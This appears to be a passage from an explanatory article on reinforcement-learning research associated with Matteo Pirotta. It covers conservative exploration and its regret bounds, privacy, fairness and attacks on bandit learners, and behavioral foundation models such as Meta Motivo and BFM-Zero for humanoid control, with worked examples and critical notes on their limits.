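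They tested CUCRL2 on a stock-ordering problem with room for six items. The best policy earned a reward of 0.603 per step and the baseline 0.565, about 6% less. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 at first lost reward at the baseline's rate, then mixed in exploratory policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. This transition came sooner when α was larger. In the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never violated the constraint at any α tested, while UCRL2 violated it for a significant share of the time, especially when α was small. UCRL2 found good policies sooner. In these runs, CUCRL2 re-evaluated its past policies at every episode, which improves its estimate of the budget but invalidates the proof of the regret bound.

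The same four researchers also returned to bandits in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020). Their algorithm did better than earlier ones in several tests. They also proposed a looser constraint that applies only at set checkpoints.

### A simpler way to set the budget

Each new type of problem had needed its own conservative algorithm and proof until *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with a single calculation. Garcelon, Pirotta and Lazaric co-authored the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022.

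Take any ordinary learning algorithm whose regret after n rounds is at most C√n. Let μ be the baseline's reward per round and Δ its shortfall from the best policy. The most that the algorithm can fall below the required reward is

C√n − (Δ + αμ) × n

This rises at first and then falls, because a learning algorithm eventually overtakes the requirement. Its peak, C²/(4(Δ + αμ)), is the most budget the algorithm will ever need. Each baseline round adds αμ to the budget, so the learner can play the baseline until it has that much and then run the ordinary algorithm without further checks.

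Suppose again that the baseline earns 10 and α is 10%, the best policy earns 12, and C is 60. The shortfall then peaks at 300 points after 100 exploratory rounds and disappears after 400. The learner needs 300 baseline rounds to cover the peak. These add 2 × 300 = 600 to its regret, an amount that does not grow if it runs longer.

This two-stage method requires knowing Δ. When Δ is unknown, a second algorithm estimates the budget as it runs, using pessimistic estimates of each policy's value, and has the same bound up to a constant factor. For MDPs with S states and episodes of H steps, the part of the regret bound due to the constraint is smaller than in the 2020 bound by a factor of S × H². Yang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the new bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

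### Privacy, attacks and fairness

Pirotta and his collaborators also studied how much regret other constraints on learners add. In *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues (2020) considered services that learn from personal data, such as health records. Under local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise to the data before sending them. The noise must be large enough that swapping one user's data for another's changes the probability of any message by at most a factor of e^ε. The researchers proved that for small ε, this requirement multiplies the lowest achievable regret by 1/(e^ε − 1). At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 9.5, so by this bound a learner needs about 90 times as many users to reach the same average loss. In a test with two states and two actions, their algorithm's regret at ε = 0.2 still looked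 almost linear after 100 million episodes.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) examined algorithms that make choices such as which advertisement to show each user. An attacker who can tamper with the feedback can make such an algorithm choose the attacker's preferred option in almost every round, and the total amount of tampering grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. A low-regret guarantee therefore offers little protection when the rewards are false.

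Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, required the expected returns of different demographic groups to stay within a set margin of each other. For small MDPs, their algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T and, with high probability, never violates this constraint during learning. Like conservative exploration, it needs an acceptable policy to start from, in this case one that satisfies the fairness constraint with room to spare. Satija and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the algorithm may achieve equality by making the better-off group worse off.

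### Limits of the baseline constraint

Conservative exploration is useful only if an acceptable baseline policy exists. A shop that has ordered stock the same way for years probably has one, and can tell from its records how much that policy earns, which the main theorems assume is known. A robot in an unfamiliar building may not have one. If the baseline is harmful, an agent that matches it still meets the constraint.

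The constraint also applies to total reward, not to individual actions. In the worked example, if rewards could be negative, a learner could take an action that loses 91 points after 100 baseline rounds, or one that loses 9,991 points after 10,000. A longer record of good behavior thus permits a worse single action, which is the opposite of what one would want from a machine that could injure someone. Yang and colleagues distinguish their constraint from the kind used in safe reinforcement learning, which limits the expected cost at each stage regardless of what came before.

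Other researchers have since tightened the constraint. Du, Wang and Huang, in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply it to the rewards the learner receives instead of their expected values. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires every episode to meet the constraint separately, so the agent cannot use good episodes to offset a disastrous one.

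Most of the theorems apply to problems with few states or to problems where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Satija and colleagues built a neural-network version of their method and tested it on simulated robots, but this version satisfies the fairness constraint only approximately.

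## Behavioral foundation models and humanoid control

The methods described so far learn one task at a time. If the gardener took up flowers as well, the rewards would change and learning would start over. In more recent work, Pirotta studies whether an agent can instead practice without any reward and then perform a task as soon as someone specifies it. Researchers call a policy trained this way a behavioral foundation model, by analogy with language models, which also go through one long round of training and then respond to prompts. Here the prompt is a reward, a goal or a motion to copy. If the model needs no further training for the new task, its performance is called "zero-shot".

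### Successor measures and the FB representation

An agent can prepare for unknown rewards because the way a policy moves through the world does not depend on them. Rewards only determine what each visit to a state is worth. The successor measure records the visits. It is the discounted frequency with which a policy will visit each future state s′ after taking action a in state s:

M(s′ | s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the state at step t + 1 is s′), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

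The value of the action, counting rewards from the next state onward, is each state's visits times its reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) × r(s′), summed over all states s′

Evaluating one policy on a new reward therefore requires only a new sum, but this does not find the best policy for that reward. A full table of M would also be impossibly large for a robot.

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, addressed both problems with the forward-backward (FB) representation. It consists of two learned functions, each of which produces a vector of d numbers. The forward vector F(s, a, z) summarizes where the agent will go, and the backward vector B(s′) summarizes how an agent can get to s′. Multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results (the dot product) gives the successor measures of a whole family of policies:

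M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′, and z is the prompt, another vector of d numbers, which selects one policy from the family. Putting this into the formula for the value gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) × B(s′) × r(s′)

The sum on the right is the average backward vector in the training data, with each state's vector weighted by its reward. It doesn't depend on the policy or the current state, so it contains everything the model can use about the reward. Touati and Ollivier use this average as the prompt z. The value of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z, and they define the policy for z as the one that always takes the action with the highest value. Policy iteration would not change this policy, because it already takes the best actions according to its own values. The policy is therefore optimal if F and B are exact.

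Training uses recorded transitions without rewards. The visits predicted from a state should equal one visit to the next state plus γ times the visits predicted from that next state. Training reduces the difference between these two quantities for many random prompts.

### An example with three states

Suppose a robot stands in a hall between a kitchen and a study, and stays for good in whichever room it enters. With γ = 0.8, it will spend 5 discounted steps there. If the training data cover the three states equally, vectors of two numbers are enough:

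| State | Backward vector B |
|---|---|
| Hall | (0, 0) |
| Kitchen | (3, 0) |
| Study | (0, 3) |

The forward vector is (5, 0) for going to the kitchen and (0, 5) for going to the study. The predicted number of kitchen visits when going to the kitchen is therefore 5 × 3 × ⅓ = 5, which is correct.

Now suppose each step in the kitchen earns 1 point and each step in the study earns 2. The prompt is z = ⅓ × [1 × (3, 0) + 2 × (0, 3)] = (1, 2). This makes the kitchen worth 5 and the study worth 10, so the robot goes to the study.

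Suppose the robot can also wait in the hall for 3 points a step, so that waiting forever is worth 15. The hall's backward vector is (0, 0), so its reward adds nothing to the average. The prompt is still (1, 2), and the robot goes to the study, which is worth only 10. A third number in each vector would solve this. In general, as Touati and Ollivier point out, the model treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, and d controls how many kinds of reward it can optimize well.

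### Imitation and Meta Motivo

In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (2024), Pirotta, Tirinzoni, Touati, Lazaric and Ollivier used FB models to copy behavior from a few demonstrations. One of their methods averages the backward vectors of the demonstrated states. A recording of someone walking from the hall into the study gives the prompt (0, 1.5), which sends the robot to the study. To follow a longer motion, the model can average over only the next few frames and update the prompt as it goes.

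Humanoid bodies are harder to control because they are unstable, and an agent that explores at random is unlikely to find useful movements. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025), on which Pirotta and Lazaric were joint last authors, therefore uses recordings of people to guide the training. Its algorithm, FB-CPR (for "conditional policy regularization"), turns each recording into a prompt by the averaging method. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the recorded states for a prompt from those the policy visits under the same prompt. The policy then maximizes F · z plus a bonus for visiting states that resemble the recorded ones. The recordings need to show only the body's movement, not the forces that produced it.

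They used FB-CPR to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body through 69 numbers, 30 times a second. The training data were 8,902 motions from the AMASS motion-capture collection, about 29 hours in total, and the agent practiced for 30 million steps. The tests covered 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 motions held back from training:

| Test | Base model (25 million parameters) | Largest model (288 million) | Best method trained on each task separately |
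|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Poses reached | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| New motions tracked | 83% | 84% | 94% |

The base model achieved 73.4% of the performance of the task-specific methods, averaged over all categories. It took about 12 seconds to compute a prompt from a reward and run a ten-second episode. A planner with access to the true simulator scored 18% higher on rewards but took at least 30 minutes.

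Return also does not measure how human-like a movement looks. Fifty evaluators compared clips of the base model with clips of TD3, the algorithm trained separately for each reward and pose. In the reward tasks, they found the two about equally successful, but judged the base model more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. A reward such as "move forward" does not specify how to move, and the model learns that from the recordings. It had trouble with movements on the ground because they are unlike most of the recordings. It also cannot handle objects or navigate because it senses only its own body.

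When the zero-shot prompt is poor, researchers can search for a better one without changing the network. Harshit Sikchi, Pirotta and others did this in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) and improved on zero-shot performance by 10–40%.

### BFM-Zero

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) brought the approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controlled joints. Pirotta and Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University jointly advised the project. The training took place entirely in simulation, with 1,024 environments running in parallel, and totaled about 192 million steps, or 44 days of movement. It used 40 motion recordings of several minutes each from the LAFAN1 collection, adapted to the robot's body.

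Because simulated physics is never quite right, the researchers changed the masses of body parts by up to 5%, altered the friction, added sensor noise and pushed the robot. The policy received only what the real robot can sense, such as joint angles and rotation, along with its last four observations and actions. The networks that evaluated the policy during training also received the simulator's exact data, which the finished robot does not need.

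The prompt is a vector of 256 numbers, and an operator can produce it in three ways:

- **From a reward.** The operator writes a function that scores body states, such as one that rewards holding the wrists above one meter. The program applies it to as many as 400,000 stored states and averages their backward vectors, weighted by score.
- **From a goal.** The prompt is the backward vector of the target pose.
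- **From a motion.** The prompt combines the backward vectors of the next few frames (three on the real robot) and changes as the motion proceeds.

The table shows the results in simulation. Each error is the distance between the actual and target joint angles, in radians over all 29 joints together. The highest possible return is 500.

| Model and test | Tracking error | Pose error | Return on 24 rewards |
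|---|---|---|---|
| Idealized model with exact data and fixed physics | 1.07 | 1.03 | 299 |
| BFM-Zero, varied physics | 1.10 | 1.14 | 222 |
| BFM-Zero, different simulator | 1.08 | 1.10 | 207 |
| BFM-Zero, different simulator, motions and poses from AMASS | 1.03 | 1.47 | (same rewards) |

Tracking was barely worse under the more realistic conditions, but the return fell by 26%. Reward prompts were unreliable because each depends on which stored states the program happens to sample. Even for standing still, some samples produced very poor policies.

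On the real robot, one model followed dances, fighting moves and several styles of walking. It moved between random target poses, settling close to any that were physically impossible. With reward prompts it sat, crouched, and walked backward with its arms raised. It stayed up when kicked in the leg, and after someone dragged it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its pose. When the researchers attached a 4 kg weight to its torso, the original prompt for standing on one leg failed within five seconds. A new prompt, found by searching in simulation, kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

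Most of this evidence consists of demonstrations. The researchers measured tracking on the robot for six motions, and the error was roughly 40% higher than in the simulation with varied physics. They describe the increase as slight and put it at 0.0117 radians per joint, apparently by dividing the difference in total distance by 29, the number of joints. This understates the increase, because the distance is calculated from squared joint errors. If the error were spread evenly, it would be about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation.

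### What "safe" means for the robot

Li and colleagues write that an auxiliary critic in BFM-Zero "imposes safety and physical feasibility constraints". A critic is a network that predicts future rewards, and this one predicts penalties. The largest penalty, with a weight of 10, is for pushing a joint to its limit, which can damage the hardware. Rolling the ankles has a weight of 4, slipping feet 2, and contact between parts of the robot's own body 1. Badly angled feet and abrupt changes of action have smaller weights. During training, the policy maximizes

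F · z + 0.05 × (critic for human-like motion) + 0.02 × (critic for penalties)

This discourages unsafe motion without forbidding it. A motion expected to incur 10 points of penalty loses only 0.2 in this sum, so the policy will still choose it if it raises the other terms by more than that. Unlike safe policy iteration and conservative exploration, BFM-Zero comes with no guarantee, and "safe" here means that training penalized certain harmful movements. The penalties concern only the robot's own body. None covers hitting a person, and the policy has no camera to detect one.

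Without the penalties, the real robot became highly unstable, because it placed its feet imprecisely and used large motor commands that the simulator models badly. In simulation, removing the penalties made little difference and sometimes improved the scores, so a good simulated score is weak evidence that a policy is safe to run on the hardware.

### TD-JEPA and jumpy world models

*TD-JEPA*, a 2026 conference paper by Marco Bagatella, Pirotta and others, presents an alternative to FB. The method learns a compact description of each state by predicting the descriptions of the states that different policies will reach later. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) reimplemented both methods in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*. In their tests, TD-JEPA's average score was higher than FB's in four of ten groups of tasks and lower in five.

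A single prompt is often not enough for a long task, such as crossing a maze or stacking several cubes. Farebrother and colleagues handle such tasks with jumpy world models, which extend the method of *Temporal Difference Flows*. In that method, a network learns to turn random noise gradually into a plausible future state, drawn from a policy's successor measure. During training, the network matches the observed next state with weight 1 − γ and its own prediction from that next state with weight γ. It can then predict a state many steps ahead directly, whereas a one-step model has to predict every intermediate state and accumulates errors.

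To plan, the program samples a future state under one policy, continues from there under another, and computes a weighted sum of the sampled states' rewards. It compares hundreds of these sequences, takes the first action of the best one, and can plan again later. In a simulated task with four cubes, policies that imitate recorded behavior never succeeded on their own, but planning with them succeeded 76% of the time. In the largest maze, planning with the same kind of policy raised the success rate only from 0% to 3%.

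The paper's headline result is a 200% relative improvement over planning one action at a time with a one-step world model, averaged over long tasks and several types of policy. The improvement over picking the best single policy at each step was 89%.

### Can one representation serve every reward?

Zheng and colleagues proved that exact FB representations need at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. Their test problem has the same layout as the hall, kitchen and study. With three states, three actions and rewards that may depend on both, an exact representation needs nine dimensions. A robot's states and actions are continuous, so no finite number of dimensions is enough, and for some rewards the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large.

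In practice, adding dimensions does not always help either. When Li and colleagues varied the length of BFM-Zero's prompt, the average return rose from 214 with 32 numbers to 307 with 512, then fell to 252 with 1,024. On some of the tasks where the largest model did badly, a search found much better prompts, so the model had learned the behavior but the averaging formula had not produced the right prompt for it.

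Another doubt is whether FB converges during training. F depends on the policies, and the policies depend on F, so the target moves as the model learns. Zheng and colleagues showed that the usual proof of convergence fails for this reason, though they did not prove that FB cannot converge. In their three-state test, FB still had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps. They proposed learning the successor measure of one fixed policy instead, then improving on that policy once for each prompt. This version converged almost perfectly and scored higher than FB in eight of ten groups of tasks, though in several cases by only a few points. However, it has an easier target, and a single improvement may not reach the best policy. The tests also did not include humanoids or FB-CPR.

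In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether state features can be learned without successor measures. Their method predicts the features of the next few states and adds a penalty that keeps the features of different states from becoming too similar. On 16 standard tasks, its results against FB were mixed. The method scored 733 to FB's 567 at making a four-legged robot jump, but 493 to 977 at making a two-legged one flip. With data that covered few behaviors, it beat all the alternatives in five of six tasks. It was competitive on Meta Motivo's 45 rewards, but it still learned successor measures for its policies and used FB-CPR's guidance from human recordings. This suggests that how a model learns its features matters less than the FB theory implies, while the recordings remain important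 for humanoids.

### Unknown rewards and unfamiliar ground

Reward prompts require someone to score a large set of states in advance. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, using the same kind of optimism as UCRL2. Their agent keeps a range of prompts that fit the rewards it has received so far and follows the most promising one. If the model is perfect and its features can express the reward exactly, the agent's regret after n episodes is at most of order d√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulated tests, it identified the task within a handful of episodes.

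A change in the environment is harder to handle than a change of reward. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated G1 in a setup based on BFM-Zero while varying wind and gravity. Tested under conditions within the training range, the model had a tracking error of 133, compared with 117 for a model trained without the variation. The error was higher because the model averaged its actions over conditions it could not tell apart. A network that inferred the conditions from recent movement reduced the error to 122.

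BFM-Zero also cannot detect stairs. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a depth camera but keeps the terrain out of the backward vectors, so a prompt for walking forward is the same on a staircase as on a flat floor. The policy adapts the steps to what the camera shows. It is also given an explicit heading and speed, because without them the robot drifted off course or stepped in place in front of obstacles. A real G1 climbed stairs and, when pushed beside them, stepped up instead of hitting the edge.

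In simulation, with motions it had not trained on, P-BFM regained its course and speed after 61% of pushes, compared with 17% for UFO, an FB-based controller without vision. Wang and colleagues did not compare P-BFM with BFM-Zero. Yitang Li was a lead author of both the P-BFM and BFM-Zero papers, so this is not an independent test of the approach.
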